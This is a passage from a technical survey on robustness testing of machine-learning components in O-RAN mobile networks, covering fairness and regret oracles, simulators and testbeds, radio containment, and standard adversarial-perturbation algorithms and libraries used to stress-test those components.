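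The model's own errors are still worth recording because an engineer can use them to trace the harm to its cause. The O-RAN test framework by Tang and colleagues reports whether each test action passed, along with measures of network performance such as data rate, latency and packet loss.

### Jain's fairness index

Fairness needs a formula before a fuzzer can use it. For $n$ users with throughputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, Jain's index is

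$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when all users get the same throughput and $1/n$ when one user gets everything. For four users at 20, 20, 2 and 2 Mb/s,

$$J = \frac{44^2}{4\,(400+400+4+4)} = \frac{1936}{3232} \approx 0.60,$$

which is below the threshold of 0.7 that Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues use.

The index depends only on each user's share of the total throughput. It is a perfect 1 when four users get 2 Mb/s each, although two of them are worse off than in the example and nobody is better off. A tester should therefore use it alongside a measure of user throughput, such as the 5th percentile.

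### Four oracles

A harm measure gives a number, and the oracle determines whether it is bad enough to count as a failure. Often nobody knows the right output for an arbitrary network state, which software testers call the oracle problem. Four kinds of oracle can help avoid this problem.

Fixed thresholds are the easiest to apply. For example, a test might fail a steering policy whenever 5th-percentile throughput drops below 10 Mb/s. However, a fixed threshold does not account for the best throughput achievable in the state being tested. The test would fail a policy that delivers 8 Mb/s even if no policy could deliver more, and would pass one that delivers 12 Mb/s when 30 Mb/s was achievable.

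A tester can also run a conventional algorithm on the same input and compare the results. For beam prediction, Jayaweera and colleagues use a simple rule that picks the strongest of the measured beams. With 8 of 64 beams measured, their model gave cell-edge users 27% more throughput than this rule. If a small disturbance makes the model do much worse than the rule, that is good evidence of a fault.

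Occasionally losing to the conventional algorithm is normal, however. In *AdvNet*, Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) present a tool that searches for network conditions under which one algorithm performs much worse than another. They applied it to congestion control, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and compared 17 Linux algorithms with one another in two series of tests. The tool found such conditions in 448 of 544 cases. A tester who looks hard enough will probably find some state in which the conventional algorithm wins, so the oracle needs a minimum margin. This oracle also misses any failure that the two methods share.

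When no conventional algorithm exists, testers can compare the outputs of independently trained models. A vendor could train three beam predictors on different data and flag every input on which their outputs differ. Many of these differences will be harmless, because two models that each find the best beam half the time will often pick different beams of nearly equal strength. Comparing the power of the chosen beams removes most of these false alarms. A more serious problem is that the models may give the same wrong answer. Models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, which is why a perturbation prepared on a surrogate model can also work on its target.

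Metamorphic relations state how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates factorials. If it returns $r$ for $n$, it should return $r(n+1)$ for $n+1$, and a tester can check this without knowing any factorial. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned policies, writes the general form for a program $P$ and inputs $x$ and $y$ as

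$$r_i(x,y) \implies r_o(P(x),P(y)),$$

where $r_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $r_o$ the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For a channel estimator, rotating the phase of every received pilot by 30° should rotate the estimate by 30°. For a beam predictor, raising all the measurements by 3 dB should leave the chosen beam unchanged.

Relations can also cover a whole system. An internet connection that uses two paths at once, such as Wi-Fi and mobile, should never perform worse than it would with only one of them. Ahmed and colleagues found that all four Linux multipath algorithms they tested violated this rule. Relations for smaller parts may find more faults, though. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) cites an evaluation on nine applications in which relations for individual functions were 170% more effective than those for the whole application.

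As *Gimitest* notes, satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a predictor that always chooses beam 1 passes the 3 dB test every time. The relation itself may also be wrong, even if it seems safe to assume. A relation stating that switching on an extra cell never reduces throughput does not account for the interference the new cell can cause to its neighbours.

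### Separating a model's fault from an impossible situation

A search that only tries to make performance worse will drift towards states in which no algorithm could do well, such as a network with most of its cells switched off. Regret avoids this by measuring the gap between the model's decision and the best achievable one in the same state:

$$R(s) = U(s,a^*) - U(s,a).$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the model's decision, $a^*$ is the best achievable decision, and $U$ is a measure of service such as the slowest user's throughput. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) uses regret to generate practice tasks for a web-browsing agent. It explains that regret is highest on tasks that the best policy would finish quickly but the current one fails. These cases are also the most useful to a tester because they show that a better decision was available.

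Suppose four phones share three cells, and each cell divides its time equally among its phones. Phones 1 and 2 are near cell A, which can deliver 40 Mb/s, so they get 20 Mb/s each. Phones 3 and 4 are out of range of A but can reach cells B and C. B is far away and can deliver only 4 Mb/s to them in total. C is close and could deliver 40 Mb/s. The learned policy puts them on B whether or not C is working, while a conventional rule picks the cell with the strongest signal.

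| | Cell C has failed | Cell C is working |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 20, 20, 2, 2 Mb/s | 20, 20, 2, 2 Mb/s |
| Strongest-signal rule | 20, 20, 2, 2 Mb/s | 20, 20, 20, 20 Mb/s |
| Best possible assignment | 20, 20, 2, 2 Mb/s | 20, 20, 20, 20 Mb/s |
| Fairness threshold of 0.7 | Learned policy fails | Learned policy fails |
| Regret for the slowest phone | 0 | 18 Mb/s |

The learned policy fails the threshold test in both states because it produces the same throughputs in each. When cell C is down, every algorithm fails the test, so retraining the policy would not help. The operator needs to repair the cell or add capacity. When C is working, only the learned policy fails, and the regret of 18 Mb/s measures its mistake.

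In beam selection, a simulator can find the best decision by trying all 64 beams. Zolotukhin and colleagues state sum-rate relative to the rate with the best beam, which is close to a regret measure. Assigning four phones to three cells allows at most 81 assignments, but 40 phones and seven cells allow $7^{40}$, or about $6\times10^{33}$. At that size, the tester can run several reference algorithms and use the best result in place of $U(s,a^*)$. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the performance of an existing implementation is "feasible by definition", so the estimated regret can be too low but not too high. A clearly positive estimate means that a better decision existed, but an estimate of zero does not show that the model made the best decision, because the reference algorithms may all have missed it too.

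The reference should also have no information that the model lacked. *Network Utility Maximization in Adversarial Environments* (2017) proves that an adversary with unlimited control over network conditions can make either the regret or the queue of waiting data grow at least in proportion to time, for any policy that cannot see the future. A reference that knows in advance when a cell will fail will therefore make any real policy look bad. Limiting the adversary also helps. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) describes a search for bandwidth conditions that trouble a video-streaming policy. The search scores conditions by the policy's gap to the optimum minus a penalty for abrupt changes, which discourages wild swings that no policy could follow.

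False reports complicate the comparison. In the power-allocation test described earlier, where one phone reported a false position, the model's regret is near zero when calculated from the reported positions but positive when calculated from the true ones. The second figure measures the actual harm. Running a conventional algorithm on the same false report shows whether the learned model made that harm worse. If both perform equally badly, the remedy is to check the reports, and retraining the model would achieve little.

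On real equipment, measurement error can affect which decision appears best. For its beam-prediction tests, a 3GPP working group agreed to treat the signal strength a phone reports for a beam as approximately correct if the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough, but left the required ratio for further study. Because phones round these reports to whole decibels, a regret of half a decibel in such a test means little.

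### Targeted and untargeted objectives

Any change in the output counts as a failure under an untargeted objective, while a targeted objective requires a particular output $t$ chosen beforehand, $f(x+\delta)=t$. Zolotukhin and colleagues note that someone attacking beam selection might accept any wrong beam or try to force one of the worst.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and the two success rates can differ widely. The power-saving rApp in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks* has six possible outputs, which switch either or both capacity cells on or off. One perturbation changed 90% of its decisions and produced the chosen output in 69% of attempts. Another, with a smaller budget and a different surrogate, changed 23% of the decisions but never produced the chosen output. Reporting only the untargeted rate would make this second attack look partly successful.

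Neither rate measures harm directly. Switching on a cell that nobody needs wastes electricity, while switching off two cells at a busy time slows down everyone nearby. An untargeted rate counts these errors equally. A fuzzer can avoid choosing a target by searching for the decision with the greatest regret. If a detector has only two outputs, every successful change produces the other one, but the tester should still search separately for missed attacks and false alarms.

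### Brief and lasting harm

A wrong decision does more damage the longer it stands. If an xApp revises its decisions every 100 milliseconds, a mistake that cuts a phone's throughput by 18 Mb/s loses 1.8 megabits before the next revision. If an rApp revises its policy every 15 minutes, the same mistake would lose 16,200 megabits, or about 2 gigabytes. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks* similarly notes that an attacker may have to keep perturbing an xApp's inputs because each effect soon passes, while small effects on an rApp can build up over time.

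Harm can also continue after its cause ends. Ahmed and colleagues found a fault in Linux that can make a connection slow down abruptly and never recover, and a maintainer of the affected algorithm confirmed it. A test that stops when the disturbance ends would record this as a brief dip. The test harness should keep measuring afterwards and report whether the network returns to normal and how long that takes.

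The order of the errors also matters, because ten bad beams in a row could drop a call, while ten scattered over a drive might cause only barely noticeable dips. Hosseini and colleagues measured a model's longest run of successful predictions over 100 consecutive moments of a drive.

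## Building the test setup

A tester needs only a laptop and a file of recorded measurements to catch a beam predictor choosing beam 41 instead of beam 12. Testing a steering policy takes at least a simulated network, because moving a phone changes the load on two cells and recorded loads don't change in response. Some faults, such as a decision that arrives too late, appear only when real software runs in real time. Trials get slower and more expensive as the setup gets closer to a real network, so it makes sense to search for faults on a simpler setup and check the findings on a more realistic one.

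### Four levels of realism

| Setup | Rough time per trial | Main cost | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data set | Milliseconds | A laptop | Wrong outputs for recorded or altered inputs | Effects of a decision on later inputs |
| Simulator | Under a second to minutes | Computing time | Poor service across many phones and cells | Faults in real equipment |
| Emulated network with a real controller | One control loop or more | Emulator licence, server | Late decisions, interface faults | Radio effects |
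| Software radios with an open-source 5G stack | Seconds to minutes | Radios, computers, staff time | Effects of real hardware and propagation | Behaviour of large networks |

RadioML is a family of data sets for modulation recognition. According to *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021), the widely used 2016.10a version has 220,000 signals of 128 samples each, covering 11 modulations and signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. DeepSig, which made RadioML, now offers its old data sets without support for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers create their own from real data. Researchers still use 2016.10a, however. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combined it with a newer set and built its attacks from 1,000 test signals, all at 10 dB, so the results give little evidence about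 weaker signals. RadioML labels each signal only with its modulation and noise level, so a tester can count misclassified signals but cannot calculate the resulting loss in data rate.

DeepMIMO (2024) is better suited to beam prediction. It is a database of channels that ray-tracing programs calculated for particular places by following radio waves as they bounce off buildings. A tester can use a stored channel to calculate the strength of all 64 beams and therefore the regret of any choice. Loading a scenario takes seconds, whereas repeating the ray tracing can take hours or days. One campus scenario with 85,000 possible phone positions downloads in about five seconds at 50 Mb/s. Scenarios have version numbers, which helps two teams test on the same data.

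A simulator can calculate channels for any layout the search produces. NVIDIA's free simulator, *Sionna 2.0*, has three packages: a ray tracer, a simulator of single radio links, and a simulator of whole networks that approximates the detailed radio processing. The ray tracer can also compute gradients, which show how the channel changes with building materials or antenna patterns (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, *Sionna RT*, 2025). A fuzzer could use these gradients to guide its search.

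Version 2.0 moved from the machine-learning library TensorFlow to PyTorch, so older test scripts may need rewriting. Cammerer (2026) reports in *Agentic AI for Wireless Research* that the conversion took one person-month with AI coding tools, compared with an estimated 18 by hand, and that more than 1,300 unit tests were used to check the result. Anyone repeating an older experiment should still install the version it used.

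Sionna does not include an O-RAN controller. *ns-O-RAN* (2023) connects the network simulator ns-3 to a near-real-time RIC, so an xApp can run on real controller software while the base stations and phones are simulated. *Ns3 meets Sionna* (2024) combines ns-3's higher protocol layers with Sionna's more realistic channels. This realism can slow the simulation. The paper cites an earlier project that added ray tracing and a fading model to ns-2, the predecessor of ns-3, which then took 100 times as long to run.

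Some emulators imitate the network around a real controller so that the controller can be tested. Keysight's RICtest, a commercial product, models phones and hundreds of cells, and exchanges messages with the controller over standard O-RAN interfaces. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* used it to test the power-saving rApp described earlier, with up to 55 phones entering and leaving the capacity cells. The emulator tests the path from measurement to command and back, but it produces no radio samples, so it cannot test a channel estimator.

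For its xApp tests, the same paper used real radios. One computer ran the base station and another ran the phone, each using the open-source srsRAN software and a USRP B210 software radio. A third radio acted as the jammer. The team used a simplified version of the E2 interface, so these tests would not reveal faults in the standard one. Computing a perturbation with one surrogate took four seconds, which was too long for most of the inputs, and tests on a stored data set would have hidden this problem.

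OpenAirInterface is another open-source 5G stack. *Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies* (2024) shows that its throughput depends on the radio unit, the phone and the configuration, so a test report should name all three. The software options are also changing. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a foundation to develop OCUDU, an open-source central and distributed unit. Its founding members include SRS, the company behind srsRAN.

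### The Open AI Cellular testing framework

Tang and colleagues designed their framework, part of the Open AI Cellular research project, to automate tests of xApps and rApps. To use its software, OAIC-T, the tester writes a configuration file that describes the environment and lists the machines involved, and a script that lists the test actions in order. A server reads both files and sends the actions to programs called "actors", which carry them out on one or more machines.

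Each actor has two adapters. The simulation adapter runs as a test xApp or rApp and exchanges data with the network through ordinary software connections. The radio adapter acts as a phone and transmits through a software-defined radio. Each actor also has an "AI core", which can generate new test actions during the run, for example by fuzzing.

Tang and colleagues use a scheduler as an example. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a learned scheduler starves low-priority phones when demand is high. The test could run as follows:

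1. The configuration file lists three actors and their network addresses. The script tells each one to join the network and request capacity at a certain priority.
2. The server checks that the script is complete, extracts the sequence of actions and sends each actor its part.
3. The actors make their requests, the scheduler divides the capacity, and the actors record the service they receive.
4. The AI core chooses the next requests from these results. If it uses reinforcement learning, poor service earns it a high reward, so it learns which patterns of demand the scheduler handles badly.
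5. The server collects the test parameters, stores the results in a database and writes a report that marks each action as passed or failed.

A pass may mean only that an action worked, such as a phone joining the network. Every action could pass for the low-priority phone while it still receives almost no data. The tester therefore has to add an oracle for this harm, such as a minimum data rate for each priority.

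### What has been built since

The software has lagged behind this design. Open AI Cellular planned to add fuzzing and adversarial learning by June 2023 and to finish integration a year later, according to its code repository. A 2023 project poster lists simulation and software radio among OAIC-T's capabilities. But in September 2025, Open AI Cellular's *About OAIC-T* still listed the radio mode as "To be released soon", and OAIC-T worked only with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that carries samples between a software phone and a software base station without any radio transmission. The project's setup guide, *Day 3*, still used ZeroMQ and a 4G core in February 2026.

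No published work seems to have used OAIC-T to test a learned component, though researchers have used other parts of the Open AI Cellular project. *Federated Neuroevolution O-RAN* (2025) ran its xApps on the project's controller platform, with ZeroMQ in place of radios and a version of srsRAN from October 2021. Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues include two of OAIC-T's designers and acknowledge the same research grant, but they run their traffic-steering fuzzer in Sionna and leave validation on O-RAN testbeds to future work.

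Members of the project have since worked on related tools. *AI5GTest* (2025) automates checks that O-RAN components follow their specifications. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Testing and Automation* (Abdalla and Marojevic, 2026) proposes a framework for testing whether components from different vendors work together.

The platform in *RAN Tester UE* (Ueltschey, Moore and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most useful one for building a test harness. It attacks a base station from the phone's side with malformed messages, floods of connection requests or jamming. One configuration file lists every program and its dependencies, and a controller starts the programs in separate containers in the right order. The platform works over the air, and the team connected up to five software phones as well as commercial ones. Its existing attacks target protocols and the radio link,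 so a tester would have to add the perturbations and oracles for a learned component.

### Working out the time budget

The search algorithm that Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues use keeps a population of 40 simulated networks and evolves it over 25 generations, which takes 1,000 evaluations, not counting the starting population. Repeating the search 300 times, as they did, brings the total to

$$40 \times 25 \times 300 = 300{,}000 \text{ evaluations}.$$

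Whether that is practical depends on the time each evaluation takes.

| Time per evaluation | One search | 300 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 83 hours |
| 5 seconds | 1.4 hours | 417 hours |
| 15 seconds | 4.2 hours | 1,250 hours |
| 120 seconds | 33 hours | 10,000 hours |

The paper also mentions 15 iterations per trial, and its plot of search progress ends at about iteration 15. If the searches ran for 15 generations instead of 25, these times would be 40% shorter.

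Simulations can run in parallel, so 50 machines could finish 1,250 hours of work in 25 hours. Building 50 copies of a radio testbed is rarely practical, but automating the testbed can save a lot of time. Ueltschey and colleagues cut the duration of a test from over 120 seconds to 5, and the time to deploy the platform from over 28 minutes to 86 seconds. At 5 seconds per evaluation, a search of 1,000 evaluations takes about 83 minutes, although 300 such searches would still take more than two weeks.

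A black-box attack can take thousands of queries to find a perturbation for a single input. If an xApp makes one decision every 100 milliseconds, 10,000 queries take about 17 minutes, and testing 100 inputs takes about 28 hours. For an rApp that decides every 15 minutes, the same number of queries would take 104 days for one input. To avoid these delays, the tester would have to call the model directly or run an emulated network faster than real time.

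### Resets, seeds and logs

Every trial should start from the same state, because otherwise a failure may be due to an earlier trial. Between trials, phones stay attached to cells, the controller's database keeps old measurements, and some models continue to learn. For a model like the channel-quality predictor that Apruzzese and colleagues attacked, clearing the stored reports would not undo what the model has learned from them, so the harness would also have to restore a saved copy of the model. To check that resets work, a tester can repeat the same normal state about every 50 trials and see whether the results drift.

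A random seed is the number from which a program derives its random choices. Reusing the seed normally reproduces the same user movements, fading and mutations, although parallel computation on graphics processors can introduce small differences. Testers should compare two steering policies using the same seeds so that neither gets easier network conditions by chance.

The search keeps the worst results, and some of those are just bad luck. Suppose 1,000 network states are all equally good, but random fading gives each throughput measurement a standard deviation of 1 Mb/s. The worst measurement will typically be about 3.2 Mb/s below the true value. The tester therefore needs to rerun the worst states with new seeds to find out which are really bad. On real equipment, seeds control only the generated traffic and the order of the tests, so the tester has to repeat each trial and look at the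 spread.

The framework by Tang and colleagues records parameters, states and actions so that testers can replay an experiment after a software update. A useful log also includes:

- software versions, configuration files and all seeds
- the input as the harness sent it, and as the model received it after preprocessing
- the model's decision and the time it took
- the service each phone received, during the disturbance and afterwards

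All the machines need synchronised clocks. *xDevSM* (2024), a toolkit for writing xApps, compared an xApp's throughput reports with those of the traffic generator iperf3 and found that they differed by about 2%. The difference came partly from packet headers, which only the xApp counted, and partly from logs that were not aligned in time. With a failure threshold of 10 Mb/s, a difference of this size could make a phone fail at 9.9 Mb/s in one log and pass at 10.1 Mb/s in the other.

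### Keeping the signals contained

Ueltschey and colleagues list containment as a requirement for a test platform and recommend sandboxes and separate networks. These keep software and data inside the test but do not stop radio waves, so a radio test can disrupt strangers' phones. Transmitting on mobile frequencies also generally requires a licence.

The safest option is to send no radio signal at all, as with ZeroMQ. With real radios, a tester can replace the antennas with cables and add attenuators so that the signal does not overload the receiver. Phones without antenna sockets can go in a shielded box. Suppose a radio in such a box transmits at 10 dBm on 3.5 GHz, and the box weakens the signal by 80 dB. The first metre of air outside removes about another 43 dB:

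$$10 - 80 - 43 = -113\ \text{dBm}.$$

That is about 12 dB below the thermal noise in a 20 MHz channel. If someone leaves the box open, the signal is still about −73 dBm at 100 metres with a clear line of sight, which a phone can easily receive. The tester should therefore measure the leakage before starting, and have the harness stop all transmission if the controlling program crashes. A separate network identity and test SIM cards make outside phones less likely to try to connect.

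Cables remove most of the echoes and movement that make radio tests realistic. A channel emulator can simulate them by altering the signal between transmitter and receiver. *OpenRAN Gym* (2022) explains how to develop an xApp on Colosseum, a large emulator of this kind, and then move it to over-the-air testbeds.

### When a simulated failure disappears

Some failures found in a simulator never occur on real equipment. Real measurements arrive late, after averaging and rounding, and real channels contain reflections that the simulator leaves out. Failures that depend on a narrow margin are the least likely to recur on real equipment.

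Before booking time on a testbed, a tester can move the simulated phones by a metre or change the signal strengths by 1 dB, and see which failures remain. This helps because measurement errors on real equipment can prevent a failure that occurs in simulation. Suppose a simulated phone makes a needless handover because a neighbouring cell exceeds the handover threshold by 0.4 dB in four consecutive readings. On real equipment, each reading might have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 dB. The probability of staying above the threshold would then be 65.5% for one reading and $0.655^4$, or 18%, for all four, if the errors are independent. With a margin of 2 dB, the probability for all four would be 91%.

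Thousands of simulated failures are too many to check on radios, but testing a random sample gives a useful estimate of how many also occur there. A tester might take 20 simulated failures and 20 states that caused no failure in simulation. Testing each of the 40 states five times, at two minutes per run, takes 400 minutes, or just under seven hours. The tester should decide beforehand how many of the five runs must fail to confirm a failure.

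If 14 of the 20 failures recur, we can say with 95% confidence that between about 48% and 85% of all simulated failures are real. If none recur, the share is probably below 14%. These figures hold only if the 20 failures are chosen at random, because the most severe failures may be more or less likely than others to recur. Any failure among the 20 supposedly harmless states also matters because it points to a problem that the simulator misses.

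When a failure found in the simulator does not recur on the testbed, the tester can compare the model's input on the testbed with the input logged in the simulator. If they differ, the testbed did not reproduce the simulated state. The tester can then feed the simulated input directly into the component on the testbed. If the component still makes a bad decision, the model has the fault, but the conditions that trigger it may be rare or impossible in a real network. If it makes a good decision, the simulator probably used a different version of the model or its preprocessing.

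Running the same network software with and without radios also helps. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) ran two slicing experiments on two radio testbeds and repeated them in OpenAirInterface's radio simulator. NVIDIA's *Networking / Communications* page describes the Sionna Research Kit, which offers an OpenAirInterface base station with either simulated or real radios. If a failure occurs in simulation but not over the air, with software and settings otherwise the same, the likely cause is the radio hardware, the channel or the timing.

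## Perturbing inputs with known attack algorithms

Most attack algorithms come from research on image recognition, but they treat an image as a list of numbers, so they work just as well on beam strengths or radio samples. A tester with a harness and an oracle can therefore start with ready-made attacks from a library.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Let $J(x,y)$ be the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, for input $x$ and correct output $y$. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss to change every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

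$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

To force a particular wrong output $t$, the attacker computes the loss for $t$ instead and reverses the sign.

Here $\varepsilon$ limits each value separately. Radio tests more often limit the total energy, in which case the attack scales the gradient itself to length $\varepsilon$. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) sets this length from the ratio of perturbation power to noise power, PNR. Because a recorded signal already contains noise, the length works out as

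$$\varepsilon = \|x\|\sqrt{\frac{\text{PNR}}{\text{SNR}+1}}.$$

For a signal 10 times as strong as the noise, a perturbation equal to the noise is about 30% of the recorded signal's norm.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, computing a new gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big).$$

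The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same but starts from the original input. The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds part of the direction from earlier steps to each new step, which helps it escape poor local optima of the loss.

A small example shows why the extra steps help. Suppose a detector reads two scaled measurements and answers correctly whenever the margin $m = x_1x_2 + 0.1$ is positive. The input is $(0.2, 0.6)$, and the attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.5. The gradient of the margin is $(x_2, x_1) = (0.6, 0.2)$. Both components are positive, so FGSM lowers both measurements by 0.5. The margin drops from 0.22 to 0.07, and the detector still answers correctly.

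Iterating with steps of 0.25 does better. The table starts from the original input to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Input | Gradient of the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.22 |
| 1 | (−0.05, 0.35) | (0.35, −0.05) | 0.08 |
| 2 | (−0.30, 0.60) | (0.60, −0.30) | −0.08 |
| 3 | (−0.30, 0.85) | (0.85, −0.30) | −0.16 |
| 4 | (−0.30, 1.10) | (1.10, −0.30) | −0.23 |

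After the first step, $x_1$ is negative, so raising $x_2$ now lowers the margin. FGSM does not account for this because it computes the gradient only once. From step 3 on, the projection holds $x_1$ at −0.30, the limit set by the budget.

*A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) also attributes PGD's greater effectiveness to its iterative search. It applies the attacks separately to the two parts of each complex radio sample. One of its FGSM variants then restores the original phase, so only the amplitude changes.

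### Looking for the smallest change

The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong output $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c\,F(x+\delta), \qquad F(x') = \max\Big(\max_{k\neq t} z_k(x') - z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$. $F$ stays positive until $t$ has the highest score, and $\kappa$ sets how clearly $t$ has to win. The constant $c$ balances the size of the change against its success, and the attack finds a suitable value by binary search.

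For the detector above, the smallest successful change moves the input to about $(-0.15, 0.68)$, a distance of 0.36. FGSM moved it by 0.71 and failed.

DeepFool also searches for a small change to the input. It treats the model as linear around the current input, calculates the smallest change that would make this linear approximation give a wrong answer, applies that change, and repeats until the real model gives a wrong answer.

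A tester can use C&W and DeepFool to estimate how much an input must change to cause a failure, and PGD to estimate how much damage is possible within a given perturbation budget. C&W and DeepFool can look weak in comparisons at fixed budgets because they stop soon after the output becomes wrong and leave most of the budget unused.

### Attacks that need only the outputs

GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that needs the model's probability for each class. It keeps a population of perturbed copies of the input and repeatedly combines the fittest copies and mutates the results at random. The fitness for a target class $t$ is

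$$F(x) = \log f_t(x) - \log\sum_{k\neq t} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$. If a mutation raises the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the fitness rises from −2.2 to −0.8, although the label may not have changed yet. The search can therefore build on partial progress, which a bare label would not reveal.

ZOO uses scores to estimate the gradient that C&W would have computed. It raises and lowers one input value by a small amount $h$ and compares the results:

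$$g_i = \frac{F(x+he_i)-F(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

An input of 128 complex radio samples contains 256 numbers, so one full gradient takes 512 queries.

The boundary attack uses only the model's final labels. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original in random steps, keeping only those that leave the output wrong. It adjusts the length of its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the output wrong.

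HopSkipJump replaces most of this random walk with an estimate of the best direction. From a point on the boundary between right and wrong outputs, it submits $B$ small random variations $u_b$ and averages them:

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi_b u_b,$$

with $\varphi_b = +1$ if the output is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. It steps in the direction $v$, shortening the step until the output is wrong, then returns to the boundary by a binary search towards the original input.

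In the two-measurement example, the detector gives a wrong answer at $(-1.0, 0.2)$. A binary search from there towards the original input reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.44 from that input. Following the boundary can reduce this distance to 0.36, the minimum that C&W looks for. Neither step needs access to gradients or scores.

| Algorithm | Access to the model | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
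| FGSM, PGD, BIM, MIM | Parameters | The greatest loss within the budget |
| C&W, DeepFool | Parameters | The smallest change that causes an error |
| GenAttack | Score for every class | A higher score for the chosen class |
| ZOO | Score for every class | The smallest change that causes an error |
| Boundary, HopSkipJump | Final output, and one input that already fails | The smallest change that causes an error |

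All of these attacks also need the exact input they perturb. The survey by Zolotukhin and colleagues groups ZOO with the attacks that need only final labels, but the formula it gives for ZOO uses scores. A tester whose component returns only a beam number would have to use an attack from the last row.

### Changing the objective for regression

For regression models, where the aim is to make the error as large as possible, the survey gives the objective

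$$\max_\delta \|f(x+\delta)-y\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|S^{-1/2}\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is usually the covariance matrix of the inputs. This weighting allows larger changes to measurements that normally vary a lot. Close to $x$, the change in output is about $\mathcal{J}\delta$, where $\mathcal{J}$ is the matrix of the output's derivatives. A singular value decomposition of $\mathcal{J}S^{1/2}$ then gives the most damaging direction without any search.

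FGSM and PGD carry over almost unchanged because they need only a loss, but a tester can easily make FGSM fail by accident. If no true value is available and the tester uses the model's output on the unperturbed input as $y$, the squared error and its gradient are both zero at the starting point. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, which makes the model look perfectly robust. PGD's random start avoids this problem.

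C&W, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump require the tester to set a threshold above which an output counts as wrong, such as an estimation error of 10% of the channel's energy.

### Six attack libraries

Zolotukhin and colleagues compared six open-source Python libraries in their survey. The table summarises their findings and adds each library's latest release listed in package records.

| Library | Models supported in 2022 | Attacks | Measures of robustness | Latest release |
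|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Major neural-network frameworks, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost | White-box, score-based, decision-based; one for decision trees | Smallest successful change, sensitivity to input changes | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Foolbox | Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, Theano, MXNet | White-box, GenAttack, boundary, HopSkipJump | Success under criteria that the user can define | 3.3.4, March 2024 |
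| CleverHans | Keras, TensorFlow | Mostly white-box | Accuracy under attack | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
| AdverTorch | PyTorch | White-box, two simple score-based | None described | Documentation still at 0.1 |
| DeepSec | PyTorch | White-box | The widest range, including computing time | Not established |
| Advbox | Five frameworks, including PaddlePaddle | A few white-box attacks, random noise | None described | Not established |

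DeepSec offers the most measures, but the survey cites a report that DeepSec implemented several attacks and defences incorrectly, which makes its results hard to trust. Advbox bases its attacks on Foolbox, so a tester loses little by using Foolbox directly.

ART is the best maintained. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025, and OpenTrain records a code change that December. PyUp dates the latest Foolbox release to March 2024. Foolbox now supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, but its maintainers still test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, an old version, and only expect newer ones to work. Snyk's *cleverhans* page shows no CleverHans release since 2021, although ecosyste.ms records a code change in April 2024. AdverTorch's instructions refer to Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.0. Anyone using the older libraries should install them in a separate environment with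 the software versions they were written for.

Few of ART's recent additions concern mobile networks. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* lists two new attacks, a detector for adversarial examples and support for scikit-learn models with several outputs, which could help with a model that forecasts several KPMs at once. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, the next version added a robustness score based on generative models and support for newer image-detection models, and dropped support for MXNet and TensorFlow 1.

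ART supported tabular data before the survey appeared, since version 1.0 already covered tables and conventional models, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* post. However, a tool that accepts tables can still produce perturbed rows that don't make sense. In *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Silva (2025) built AURORA, a tool for tabular data, and tried it on two models trained on network flows. Most existing attacks, designed for images, produced invalid or unrealistic rows, and their success rates fell once Silva corrected the rows.

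AURORA also gives less weight to adversarial examples that lie far from the original row. That may be reasonable when the attacker has to avoid notice. But an attacker who owns the phone can send a very different measurement, as the attacks by Apruzzese and colleagues showed, and the weighting would then understate the danger.

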